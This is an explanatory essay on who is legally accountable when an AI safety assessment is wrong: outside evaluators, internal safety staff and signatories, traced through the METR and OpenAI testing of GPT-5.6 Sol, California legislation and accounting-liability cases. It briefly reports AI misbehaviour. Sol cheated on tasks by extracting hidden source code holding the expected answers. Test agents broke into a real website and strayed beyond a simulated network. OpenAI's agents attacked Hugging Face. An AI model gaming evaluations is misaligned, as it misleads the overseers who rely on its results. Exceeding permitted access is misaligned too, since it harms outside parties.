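# Who answers for a wrong AI safety assessment: the accountability of outside evaluators, internal safety staff and signatories

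## What an AI safety assessment is and who stands behind it

An AI safety assessment is a documented judgement about the dangers of an AI system or the safeguards around it. It can be a test report of a few pages or an audit of a whole company. The developer's own employees do the core of the work. They test a new model for abilities such as breaking into computers or helping to make a biological weapon, and the company publishes the findings in a system card, a long technical document released with the model. Since the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023, developers have also let outside evaluators, which are separate organisations, test their models or check their reasoning.

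Boards approve releases, hospitals buy access and legislators delay rules on the basis of safety assessments they had no part in. If an assessment was wrong because somebody lied or was careless, the blame could fall on the outside evaluator, the developer's internal safety staff (the employees who test models, review the tests or advise on release) or the signatory, whose name certifies the assessment or the release decision and who may since have left the company. The law gives them little specific guidance so far. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the standards of care for deploying the most capable, or "frontier", systems as unsettled. A standard of care is the level of competence a court uses to judge whether conduct was careless, so a company that deploys such a system today cannot be sure what a court will later expect of it.

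### One claim, from test to release

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a convenient example because both the developer and an outside evaluator published accounts of the testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that no model in the family reaches the High threshold for AI Self-Improvement, roughly the ability to speed up AI research itself. OpenAI wrote that threshold as part of its Preparedness Framework, an internal rulebook that sorts dangerous abilities into levels, with Critical above High. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, had criticised this practice across the industry at a 2024 workshop, saying that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves" (summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024).

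Internal teams usually work in two stages, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers. They assess what the model can do, then whether the mitigations are good enough. Outside assessors may confirm or supplement either stage. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the family, one of these assessors was METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit. METR (2026) used its own suite of software tasks to estimate the model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. OpenAI let METR remotely query the finished model and a "railfree" version of it, and read the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). It also gave METR a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire.

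While running the tasks, METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR scored the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours) when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend in AI capabilities and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it, that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the Critical threshold.

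OpenAI claimed that Sol falls short of High. METR vouched only that it falls short of Critical, which is a weaker claim. If Sol turned out to deserve a High rating, OpenAI's claim would be wrong, but METR's published conclusion could still be correct.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before it went out on 26 June 2026. The system card followed on 9 July. Apollo Research, which specialises in evaluating models for deceptive behaviour, contributed tests of Sol for strategic deception and sabotage. The card's title page gives the company's name and a date, but not the name of the person who approved the release.

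The developer decides whether to deploy a model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments help inform the company's deployment decisions. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that its decision to deploy the model was "informed by the testing". The employees who advise on such decisions work to a launch date, and Brundage and colleagues point to internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early.

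### Evaluation, audit and assurance

Journalists and legislators tend to call all of this auditing. The evaluators are more careful with the word, for good reason.

Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims. The purpose is assurance, which means giving outsiders grounds to believe that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

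Suppose a developer announces that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with poisons. Someone who sends the model a thousand such requests and counts the refusals has evaluated the model. Someone who obtains the developer's logs and confirms the 99% figure has verified a claim. An auditor would also ask who chose the requests, whether the developer withheld worse results, and whether it tested the same version it sells. Confidence in the answers depends heavily on the auditor's access, which is why Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels.

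In some places, using the word "assurance" also has legal consequences. Danielle Supkis Cheek of the accounting-software company Caseware says in Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* that it is often a regulated term, and that her company writes "evaluation report" to avoid misusing it. Certified public accountants give assurance under a licence and published professional standards. AI evaluators have had no equivalent, though California's governor signed two laws on them in September 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

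METR has been the most explicit about what it does not provide. An early post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots that lacked the formal arrangements and access commitments METR thought such work needed. In 2026 METR still warned readers not to interpret its Sol evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". Some of its other work comes closer to verification. METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's own account of the risk that the model might work against the people using it. METR reviewed two versions, from 11 February and 3 March. When it published its review, it still expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the later version, so for a while the public could not read the report in the same form as METR had.

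Apollo Research wrote about "AI auditing" in 2023, but its policy position is that evaluations alone are not enough to assure a system's safety. In September 2026 it argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents that arose earlier in development, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Irregular, which OpenAI (2026) describes as an external cybersecurity testing partner, evaluates models by setting them hacking exercises in simulated networks.

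Governments run their own institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute states in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that its purpose is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are. It values an independent check on companies' claims but does not offer its evaluations as confident assurance that a particular system is "safe". Brundage and colleagues credit the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, with finding problems before release, which developers then fixed.

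METR, Apollo and the UK institute have all told readers, in different words, not to treat an evaluation as proof of safety. That would make it harder to hold any of them responsible for a wrong result.

### Who pays, and who reads the draft

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment, either in money or in credits for using its models. It says that some decline and that payment never depends on the result. METR is one of the assessors that take no funding from AI companies. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It does, however, make significant use of free model access from the companies it assesses. In August 2026, METR reported around $71 million in new commitments over six months.

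By contrast, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was leaving its non-profit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company committed to a public purpose. It also builds Watcher, a tool businesses use to monitor AI coding agents, so it has its own commercial interests in the industry. OpenAI's two posts on outside testing don't make clear whether Irregular accepts OpenAI's money. Taxpayers fund the UK institute, which is one of METR's supporters.

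An evaluator that refuses a company's money still depends on the company for access. Of the fifteen model evaluations listed beside METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, twelve are labeled "Partnership". The other three, done without company involvement, cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the new laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators talk to her about treading carefully because they hope the companies will "let us back in".

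The contracts give developers a good deal of control over what evaluators publish. In the excerpts that OpenAI has released, an assessor must submit its text for OpenAI's written approval before using its findings for research. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement. The assessor may disclose this information if a law or court order requires it, so someone who is harmed might first see the contract in litigation. The excerpts cover publication and confidentiality, and OpenAI has not shown whether the same contracts limit what one side can claim from the other for bad work. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers generally grant non-public access through bespoke contracts of this kind, whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the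 assessment.

It is hard to know from outside how much this control changes the reports. For Sol, METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material and intellectual property, and METR says it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR could publish such conclusions only if OpenAI chose not to use that right.

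METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the danger of AI agents running out of control inside the companies that build them. None of the four could veto the public report. But each could leave silently at any point before approving the release of its information, and could redact or anonymise details, which METR flagged only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also admits to leaving out some unflattering claims that it thought neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It stands by its conclusions, and it deserves some credit for publishing these compromises. But readers can't see the private material, so they have to trust METR's judgement about what to flag and what to leave out.

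*Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on a survey of 28 earlier works, proposes that evaluation reports routinely disclose six things: who the auditor is, the scope, the method, the access and resources, how the integrity of the process was protected, and who reviewed the result. METR already discloses much of this voluntarily in its note on Sol.

### Degrees of fault

An assessment is wrong if, for example, an evaluator reports that a model cannot carry out a cyberattack when it can. The error may be nobody's fault. The law distinguishes such cases by how much care people took and what they knew.

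A wrong report is an honest error if the evaluator took proper care. For example, the evaluator may have given the model good tools, used the best methods known at the time and described their limits, but six months later somebody discovered a prompting technique that unlocked an ability the evaluation had missed.

Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonably competent person would take in the same position. Here the evaluator left the model's safeguards on. The model refused to attack, and the evaluator reported the refusal as an inability. This mistake is avoidable. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave cybersecurity and biology testers versions with and without safeguards so that they could measure the model's underlying ability.

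Gross negligence is an extreme departure from ordinary care, though legal systems word the definition differently. Most of the test runs crashed before the model did anything, the software counted every crash as a failed attack, and nobody opened the logs, which recorded the crashes, before sending the report.

Fraud is a false statement made knowingly, or with reckless disregard for its truth, to induce someone to rely on it. An example is an evaluator that watches a model succeed at a task and reports that the model failed. Because recklessness is enough, an evaluator that certifies results it never looked at, not caring what they were, may also commit fraud, even if nobody can prove it knew they were bad.

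Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show how hard it is to place real conduct on this scale. OpenAI reported that Irregular had told models in a hacking exercise that they had no internet access, when a misconfiguration had given them access. The name of the exercise's fictional target happened to match a real domain, and a model broke into the real website. In the same weeks, the UK institute deliberately gave agents internet access in a test but did not tell them explicitly how they could and could not use it. Some of them went beyond the simulated network, and the institute names the missing instruction as a potential contributing cause. Both incidents involve harm during a test rather than a wrong report, but the question about care is the same. Competent engineers do misconfigure things. Whether either lapse was negligent depends on which checks a competent tester would have made before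 giving a model hacking tools, and OpenAI's account does not discuss those checks.

### The tools, and who can use them

Legal responsibility for a bad assessment also depends heavily on who is complaining. A developer that bought the assessment can point to its contract, but a stranger whom the model harmed usually has none. A person can claim in negligence only if the careless party owed them a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to act carefully towards them.

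| Tool | Who can use it | What it requires | What it can bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The parties: a developer against its evaluator, an employer against its employee | A broken promise | Damages, up to any cap in the contract |
| Civil suit | People who suffered loss, including outsiders to the contract | Fraud, or negligence plus a duty of care to the person suing | Compensation |
| Professional or regulatory sanction | A licensing body or regulator with authority over the person or firm | A breach of its rules | A fine, suspension or loss of licence |
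| Criminal charge | A public prosecutor | Proof beyond reasonable doubt, usually of intent or recklessness | A fine or prison |

The person who brings the claim receives money only from the first two, though some criminal courts can also order restitution.

### An invented case

The following case is invented, with round figures.

A developer pays an outside evaluator $400,000 to run eight safety tests on a new model. The evaluator runs three and reports that the model passed all eight. The developer's head of safety testing knows the report is false. An executive signs off on the model's release and leaves the company five months later. Fourteen months after the release, the model contributes to $200 million of harm.

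The evaluator has $1 million in assets and $5 million of professional indemnity insurance, which pays claims arising from careless professional work. Its contract lets the developer claim no more from it than the fee.

The evaluator knew that five of the tests had never taken place, so its report was a lie at least about those five, and it looks like fraud under the definitions above. The evaluator may have run the other three tests carefully. Nobody has established whether the executive knew, whether any of the five missing tests would have revealed the problem, or how much of the harm had other causes. The harm could be lost money, damaged property or injured people, which courts treat differently.

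Even if the evaluator were found liable, it could not cover the harm. If the insurer paid in full and the evaluator handed over everything it owned, the victims would share $6 million, or three cents for every dollar of harm. The developer could recover at most $400,000 under its contract.

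## The view that the developer alone should answer

Victims gain little by suing an evaluator that can pay only three cents for every dollar of harm. One response is to hold only the developer responsible for the harm its system does, whoever wrote the safety assessment. The developer could still bring a claim against the evaluator under their contract, but the evaluator would owe nothing to people outside the contract as long as it had been honest.

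Few people defend this view in full. Its parts appear separately, many of them in the public comments that informed *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The agency asked whether auditors should be liable to the public as well as to their clients for faulty audits, and left the question to courts, agencies and legislatures.

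### Control, knowledge and money

The developer decides whether to release a model, who may use it and which safeguards it has. It can also change the model after the evaluation. METR had no power to stop the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, and it depended on OpenAI for access and information. Even a careful evaluator can publish a wrong report if the developer withholds a crucial test result.

Some commenters wanted liability to follow this kind of control. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, told NTIA that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent or mitigate the harm. The developer is plainly best placed when the harm comes from the decision to release a model. But an evaluator is best placed to notice that its own test software has crashed, so the principle supports putting most, but not all, of the burden on the developer.

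The developer also earns the revenue. An outside evaluator gets at most a fee, and METR doesn't take one. If an evaluator charges $100,000 for a test and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of owing $100 million for a mistake, its expected loss is $100,000, the whole fee. It would have to buy insurance, turn the work down or charge much more, and the last isn't an option for a nonprofit that works for free.

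Liability could also change what evaluators look for. An evaluator who notices a strange result near the end of a project can investigate it and risk a public mistake, or define the project's scope to exclude it. If only a mistaken finding can lead to a lawsuit, the narrower report is safer for the evaluator but worse for everyone else. METR already confined its conclusion on Sol to the Critical threshold, and an evaluator worried about damages would probably vouch for less. This is a prediction, though, and courts could reduce the effect by treating an unreasonably narrow scope as careless in itself.

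The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, told NTIA that putting absolute liability on outside auditors would wrongly presuppose that they can audit for novel risks. That is a good argument against making an evaluator pay when it did nothing wrong, but it doesn't rule out liability for carelessness. The Future Society itself wanted developers, auditors and deployers (the businesses that put a model to use) to share liability. Anthropic, which would have to pay under a developer-only rule, wrote that holding developers solely responsible for all potential harms could hinder progress in AI.

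### Safe harbors for evaluators

If only the developer is to answer, the law has to protect the evaluator. The usual way to do this is a safe harbor, a rule that protects someone from liability if they meet stated conditions. People who propose safe harbors for evaluators often have quite different dangers in mind.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gives workable instructions for making a poison, and publishes this against the developer's wishes. The developer might sue the evaluator for breach of confidence or cut off its access. Mozilla's OAT project, which works on tools for auditing algorithms, asked for safe harbors against such retaliation. Now suppose the evaluator carelessly reports that the model refuses all requests for such instructions, and somebody uses the model to poison a neighbour. ACT-IAC, which brings together technologists from government and industry, proposed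 giving external auditors the greatest possible access to AI systems, "liability waivers" and the right to publish. A broad enough waiver would stop the neighbour from suing the evaluator.

Protection from retaliation takes nothing away from injured people, and it should help them by making more bad news public. A waiver of liability, however, removes a claim they might otherwise have had, without providing another source of compensation if the developer can't pay. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group combined the two when it suggested "narrowly-scoped" safe harbors so that auditing in good faith would not bring "undue liability risk or retaliation". The effect on injured people's claims would depend largely on what counts as undue.

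According to NTIA, only a small minority of commenters discussed safe harbors. Senator Dick Durbin warned against exempting those who "develop, deploy, and use" AI systems, a list that leaves out evaluators. Global Partners Digital thought liability waivers inappropriate more generally. NTIA did not choose between these views, but it recommended consulting the people and communities that AI affects, as well as those a safe harbor would protect.

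Retaliation looks like the more pressing problem, because OpenAI's contracts let it block an evaluator's findings. In 2026, Anthropic proposed that the law require evaluators to protect confidential information but otherwise leave them generally free to publish, including their concerns about the developer's conduct during the review. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a collection of the documents behind a California bill, reprints a committee analysis that quotes the proposal. The proposal would not change an injured person's claim against a careless evaluator.

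Even a strong safe harbor against retaliation, which can stop a lawsuit, can't make a developer invite the same evaluator back. Illinois's 2026 law partly addresses this problem by requiring large developers to hire an auditor every year and give the auditor the necessary materials, though the developer still picks the auditor.

### False statements by developers

California already holds developers responsible for some of what they say about safety. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), what a "frontier developer" says about the catastrophic risks of its models, or about its handling of those risks, must not be false or misleading in any way that matters. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer, which is one that took in more than $500 million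 with its affiliates in the previous year, must also not mislead people about whether it follows its own published safety framework.

Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning in the act. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

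- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

A false claim that a chatbot never encourages suicide would normally fall outside the ban on misstating catastrophic risk.

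The act exempts a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that sincerely believes a false claim but has no reasonable basis for it gets no exemption, so the ban covers carelessness as well as fraud.

The ban binds only developers, so an evaluator that publishes invented results doesn't break it. A developer that repeats those results in its system card has made a false statement of its own, and whether it broke the ban depends on whether it was honest and reasonable in trusting the evaluator. A clean report from a competent outsider would help the developer show that it was, unless it knew how little testing lay behind the report. Large developers must also summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks, so a company that exaggerates an evaluator's role may be misleading the public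 about how it manages those risks.

Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator could compare it with the public text. The state's Attorney General enforces the act through civil penalties. These punish the developer but don't compensate anyone the model has hurt, so victims still need a claim of their own.

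### Should a clean assessment protect the developer?

In that claim, the developer will want to point to its outside assessment. Whether this should get it off the hook occupied California's legislature for much of 2025 and 2026, in successive drafts of SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney. (It began life in February 2025 as a bill about occupational therapists' records.)

The March 2025 draft gave developers the most protection. The Attorney General would designate private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify that developers took care and followed best practices. If someone sued a certified developer over an injury or property damage, certification would be an affirmative defense, meaning that proof of it would defeat the claim even if the developer had been as careless as the plaintiff said. The only exception was intentional misconduct.

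The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis prepared for the bill's hearing, called the bill's defense "near total immunity". It gave the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the company or the software's developer, because neither had meant to hurt anyone. The certifier would at worst lose its designation. The draft did not restrict the defense to developers, so a certifier might have tried to use it too.

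Supporters argued that less exposure to lawsuits would encourage investment, and that developers would have to take heightened care to earn the certificate. The law firm Pillsbury told companies that certification could become a "strategic asset". The committee's analysts thought that the incentive would disappear once a developer had its certificate, since looking for new risks would cost money without saving any. Looking could even harm the company running the cars, because the less it knew about the software's dangers, the harder it would be to prove that it had caused an injury on purpose.

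Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, added that no special rule was needed. Courts already decide whether a defendant acted reasonably, and a company can already argue that it met a good certifier's standards. The association saw no reason why victims should lose their case because a certifier's standards were poor.

McNerney agreed to a weaker rule, which went into the bill in May 2025. Certification would create a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care. A court would assume this unless the plaintiff introduced admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. Only the developer could benefit from the presumption, so the company that ran the cars would lose its protection.

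For the pedestrian's family, this would have been much better than the March draft, and perhaps not very different from having no rule at all. A plaintiff who alleges negligence normally has to prove a lack of care anyway. An engineer's testimony that any competent developer would have tested the software at night might have been enough to overcome the presumption. The presumption would have hurt the family most if they could show that the car killed the pedestrian but couldn't yet show why, because the explanation was in the developer's files.

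The bill stalled in committee that month. McNerney revived it in January 2026 without the presumption, and with independent verification organizations (IVOs), to be designated by a state body, in place of the certifiers. The June version provided only that failing to meet the new standards would not by itself make anyone liable. A July amendment added a sentence on the effect of audits, and the governor signed the final text on 9 September 2026. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, section 8898.4(b) makes the fact that an auditor has performed an audit to a standard identified under the act "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

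The developer could therefore present the audit as evidence that it took care, and the pedestrian's family could reply that the auditor never looked at night driving or that the developer ignored the auditor's findings. Neither side would start with a presumption in its favour. Consumer Attorneys said courts could already do something close to this, so the sentence probably changes little in most cases.

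The act's wording still leaves room for disputes. Drafts collected by CalMatters show that the July version referred to an audit "on the system or model". The enacted version omits those words, so a review of a company's internal procedures might count even if the reviewer never tested the model. The act also doesn't define an identified standard, and the state agency in charge has until January 2028 to set up the scheme.

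The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, complained that these undefined standards could make voluntary audits expected in practice. The worry is reasonable, because although the act does not require any developer to hire an IVO, a plaintiff's lawyer may well tell a jury that a careful company would have hired one. Whether that would be bad depends on how good the audits turn out to be.

Section 8898.4(b) covers lawsuits about a defendant's "development, modification, or use" of AI. It does not directly address a claim that an evaluator wrote a careless report, so the evaluator's own liability depends on the general law.

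The enacted rule fits the developer-only view best of the three. Under that view, victims give up their claims against evaluators because the developer will answer. If a certificate then releases the developer, nobody answers. The Future Society had warned NTIA about "liability-washing", where companies might commission outside audits to evade liability. An affirmative defense would have given them a reason to do so.

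### An evaluator with nothing at stake

The main objection to this view is that an evaluator who is never held accountable for a bad report has less reason to write a good one. If nobody checks its work, an evaluator can save money by skipping tests. The Senate Judiciary Committee heard the argument that immunity relieves developers of the responsibility to act with appropriate care, and this applies equally to evaluators. The committee's analysts also expected certifiers that compete for business to lower their standards to attract clients.

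Developers' own lobbyists have asked for evaluators to face consequences. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations opposed AB 1405, a bill to create a register of AI auditors in California. They argued for a framework that would expose auditors to "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence. These groups have an interest in spreading responsibility beyond their members. But their position is still a problem for the developer-only view, because some of the businesses that would be held responsible don't trust evaluators who risk nothing.

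The best reply is that the developer will police the evaluator. A company that must pay for every injury wants to know about dangers before release. It can choose a competent evaluator, check the logs, withhold the fee for poor work and hire somebody else next time. The evaluator also has a reputation to protect. The threat of a lawsuit may add less than it appears to, because an evaluator that owns $1 million can't lose $100 million. Once a claim is large enough to bankrupt it, a larger one gives it no further reason to be careful.

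This reply is convincing for private testing that informs the developer's own decisions, but much weaker for a published assessment on which other people rely. A developer that wants to find problems wastes its money on a sloppy evaluator. But a developer that wants a document to show to a hospital or a legislator benefits from a sloppy evaluator that reports no problems, and may well hire it again. The developer would still be liable for any harm, but it makes the sale now, while the harm might come years later, be impossible to prove, or exceed what even a large company can pay.

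The case for holding only the developer accountable fails for fraud. A developer that conspires with its evaluator will not police it, and penalties for lying would not deter honest evaluators from useful work. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group sensibly limited its proposed safe harbor to good-faith auditing.

In the invented case, the victims would seek the whole $200 million from the developer, and would still have to prove its fault and how much of the harm the model caused. The outside report would be a poor defense because the head of safety testing knew it was false, so the developer would struggle to show that it had relied on the report in good faith. Under SB 813's first draft, however, a certificate based on that report could have defeated every claim except one for intentional misconduct. The evaluator lied about five tests, so a good-faith safe harbor would not protect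 it, and the victims could still sue it for fraud. If nobody had opened the logs and the evaluator had honestly believed that all eight tests ran, it would owe the victims nothing under a safe harbor that covered careless work, and the developer could recover no more than the fee.

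## The view that evaluators should be liable like other professionals: claims for financial loss

If an accounting firm carelessly approves false accounts, its client can sue it for its losses, and so can some of the people who lent or invested money because of those accounts. Lawyers, architects and engineers face similar claims over the opinions they give. On this view, AI evaluators should be liable in the same way.

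Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, take financial auditing as their model. They want governments to require audits of at least some AI systems, by certified auditors who follow set standards under public oversight. They think an industry of outside auditors could work well if the state regulates it and the auditors face potential legal liability. As a warning, they describe HireVue, whose software assesses job applicants. HireVue hired the auditing firm ORCAA, which found that it met a legal standard for nondiscrimination. But ORCAA had not evaluated the models more likely to produce biased results, or analysed the data behind the recommendations. A nondisclosure agreement then prevented ORCAA from answering critics who called the narrow audit misleading.

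An employer that bought the software because of such an audit might want to recover its money from the auditor. The ORCAA results came with a disclosure that they were not representative of HireVue's models, which would probably weaken the employer's claim.

*The profession that could fix AI governance hasn't been asked*, an opinion piece in Accounting Today, argues that independent verification needs an examiner from outside the company, access to the company's records, a standard set by someone else, and enforcement that gives the examiner's opinion "real consequences if it is wrong". It answers the complaint that AI changes too fast for auditors with the example of a bank, whose auditors examine the controls that govern its millions of daily transactions rather than each transaction.

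Neither piece explains in detail who could sue an evaluator. Farley and Lansang expect auditors' responsibility to develop as legislatures pass new laws and courts apply old ones to AI. For now, the best guide is how courts have treated accountants, and they have been more lenient than an outsider might expect.

### A profession without a rulebook

The Accounting Today article also supports the opposing view by calling AI assurance "pre-professional and pre-standardized". The frameworks are voluntary, evaluators see only what the company chooses to show them, and the companies help set the standards. An accountant with so little access would have to issue a disclaimer of opinion, a formal statement that the examination was too limited to support any conclusion.

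A court can judge an accountant's work against written standards. When investors in the Osborne Computer Corporation sued its auditor, Arthur Young, their expert listed more than 40 deficiencies in a single audit, according to California's Chief Justice Malcolm Lucas in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (1992). The expert could do this because the profession had published its auditing standards, and a commonly used guide to them ran to more than 1,000 pages. AI evaluators have no equivalent, so one might match the practice of its best competitors and still have an opposing expert argue three years later that it should have given the model more attempts at each task.

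This is a good reason for courts to be lenient about disputed questions of method, but not to excuse an evaluator that never opened its logs, which is clearly careless even without a rulebook.

### The developer's claim under its contract

The developer has the simplest claim, because it has a contract with the evaluator. It has to show that the evaluator broke the contract and that this caused a loss. In California a client can also sue its auditor for professional negligence.

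Suppose a developer pays $400,000 for an evaluation, releases a faulty model because the report was careless, and has to refund customers $20 million when the fault is discovered. Without a liability cap, the developer could claim the $20 million if it can prove that a careful report would have led it to fix the model before release. If the contract caps the evaluator's liability at the fee, the developer gets $400,000, or 2% of its loss.

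A liability cap lets a small evaluator work for a very large company without risking bankruptcy with every report. But if the cap is set at the evaluator's fee, the evaluator risks losing little more than that fee. For METR, which takes no payment from developers, such a cap would be zero. The parties can choose a more sensible figure, such as the amount of the evaluator's insurance. Whether a cap also protects an evaluator that lied depends on the cap's wording and the law governing the contract, but courts tend to be reluctant to let people limit liability for their own fraud.

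The developer has the clearest legal claim, but it may also prefer not to sue. By suing, it would reveal to customers and injured people that it relied on a bad report when it released the model.

A hospital that relied on the same report never agreed to the cap, so the cap ordinarily wouldn't bind it. But the hospital would have difficulty finding a legal basis for a claim of its own.

### Cardozo and the rubber importer

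The leading case on outsiders is almost a century old. In February 1924, the accounting firm Touche, Niven certified a balance sheet for Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer that relied on borrowed money. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1.07 million, but the company was insolvent. A Stern employee had written $706,843 of invented sales into the ledger. The junior accountant who noticed the new entry assumed it was correct and put off checking it. Seventeen invoices supposedly supported the entry, and a glance at them would have raised suspicion.

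Touche knew that Stern would show the balance sheet to banks and other creditors, and supplied 32 numbered copies. Nobody mentioned Ultramares, a finance company that lent Stern money after seeing a copy. Stern went bankrupt in January 1925, and a jury awarded Ultramares $187,576 for Touche's negligence.

In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court threw out the negligence claim. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo accepted that a jury could find the audit careless, but held that the firm owed a duty of care only to its client, Stern. Otherwise a thoughtless slip could expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A stranger could lend Stern any sum, months later, because of a certificate the accountants had written for a modest fee.

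Cardozo also thought that liability for carelessness would reach almost as far as liability for fraud, and that only a legislature should make so large a change. He doubted that a businessman who gets a certificate without paying for it, as one of many possible investors, would expect more than honesty.

He left room for claims by outsiders in cases like *Glanzer v. Shepard*, which his court had decided in 1922. A seller of beans asked public weighers to weigh them and give the buyer a copy of the certificate. The weight was wrong, the buyer overpaid, and the court held the weighers liable for the difference. The purpose of the job was to inform the buyer. Weighing beans is not a learned profession, so an AI evaluator can't count on escaping liability just because its field is young.

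By 1985, New York's judges had turned these decisions into a test for accountants, in a case called *Credit Alliance*. As Lucas sets it out, an outsider can claim for negligence only if:

- the accountant knew that the report would serve a particular purpose;
- a party known to the accountant was going to rely on the report for that purpose;
- the accountant did something that linked it to that party and showed that it understood the party's reliance.

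Frequent direct contact between an auditor and its client's main lender met the test. An unsolicited phone call from a lender did not.

### Section 552 and the Osborne investors

Many American courts use a somewhat looser test from section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. The Restatement is a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a private body, and has force where courts adopt it. Under section 552, a person who lost money can claim if:

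- the defendant carelessly supplied false information to guide others in their business transactions;
- the claimant belongs to a limited group whom the defendant meant to inform, or knew that its client meant to inform;
- the claimant relied on the information in the transaction that the defendant had in mind or knew about, or in a substantially similar one;
- the reliance was justifiable and caused the loss.

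The defendant needn't know the claimant's name. If a company tells its auditor that it needs the audit for a $50,000 bank loan, whichever bank makes the loan can sue. But if the auditor expressly agrees with the company that only one named bank will see the report, other banks can't sue. And if the auditor prepares an ordinary annual audit for no particular purpose, a bank that later relies on it can't sue, even though the auditor knew that lenders often read such audits.

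California adopted section 552 in the Osborne case. Osborne made the first portable personal computer for the mass market. Arthur Young approved its 1982 accounts, which showed a profit of $69,000 on sales of more than $68 million. According to the investors' expert, the company had lost more than $3 million. A senior auditor at Arthur Young had found $1.3 million in unrecorded liabilities and recommended warning Osborne's board about its accounting controls, but his superiors did not take his advice. A partner at the firm delivered 100 printed copies of the clean opinion. Osborne was bankrupt by September 1983.

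The jury rejected the investors' claims for fraud and negligent misrepresentation, but awarded them about $4.3 million for professional negligence. The California Supreme Court reversed that award, with two of the seven justices dissenting. Lucas gave each kind of claim its own rule:

- **Negligence**, meaning careless work in general: only the client can sue.
- **Negligent misrepresentation**, meaning a false statement that the auditor honestly believed without reasonable grounds: people who meet section 552 can sue.
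- **Fraud**: anyone whose reliance the auditor could reasonably foresee can sue.

If an evaluator uses a sloppy method, its client can sue over the method itself. In California, an outsider who sues has to identify a false statement in the report and show that the evaluator intended it for people like them.

New Jersey's highest court had gone further in 1983, letting people sue a careless auditor if the auditor should have foreseen that the company would give them the accounts for its proper business purposes. The judges expected this to make firms more thorough, but few other courts followed. A later court opinion, reprinted in a casebook chapter called *Economic Harm*, describes the foreseeability test as generally disfavoured. It adds that judges in that state apply ordinary negligence principles when a professional's carelessness physically injures someone.

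Insurers who rely on audits get no special treatment. In *Industrial Indemnity Co. v. Touche Ross & Co* (1993), a California appeals court held that the new rule from the Osborne decision applied even to a verdict that a jury had returned almost a year before that decision.

### The takeover of Fidelity

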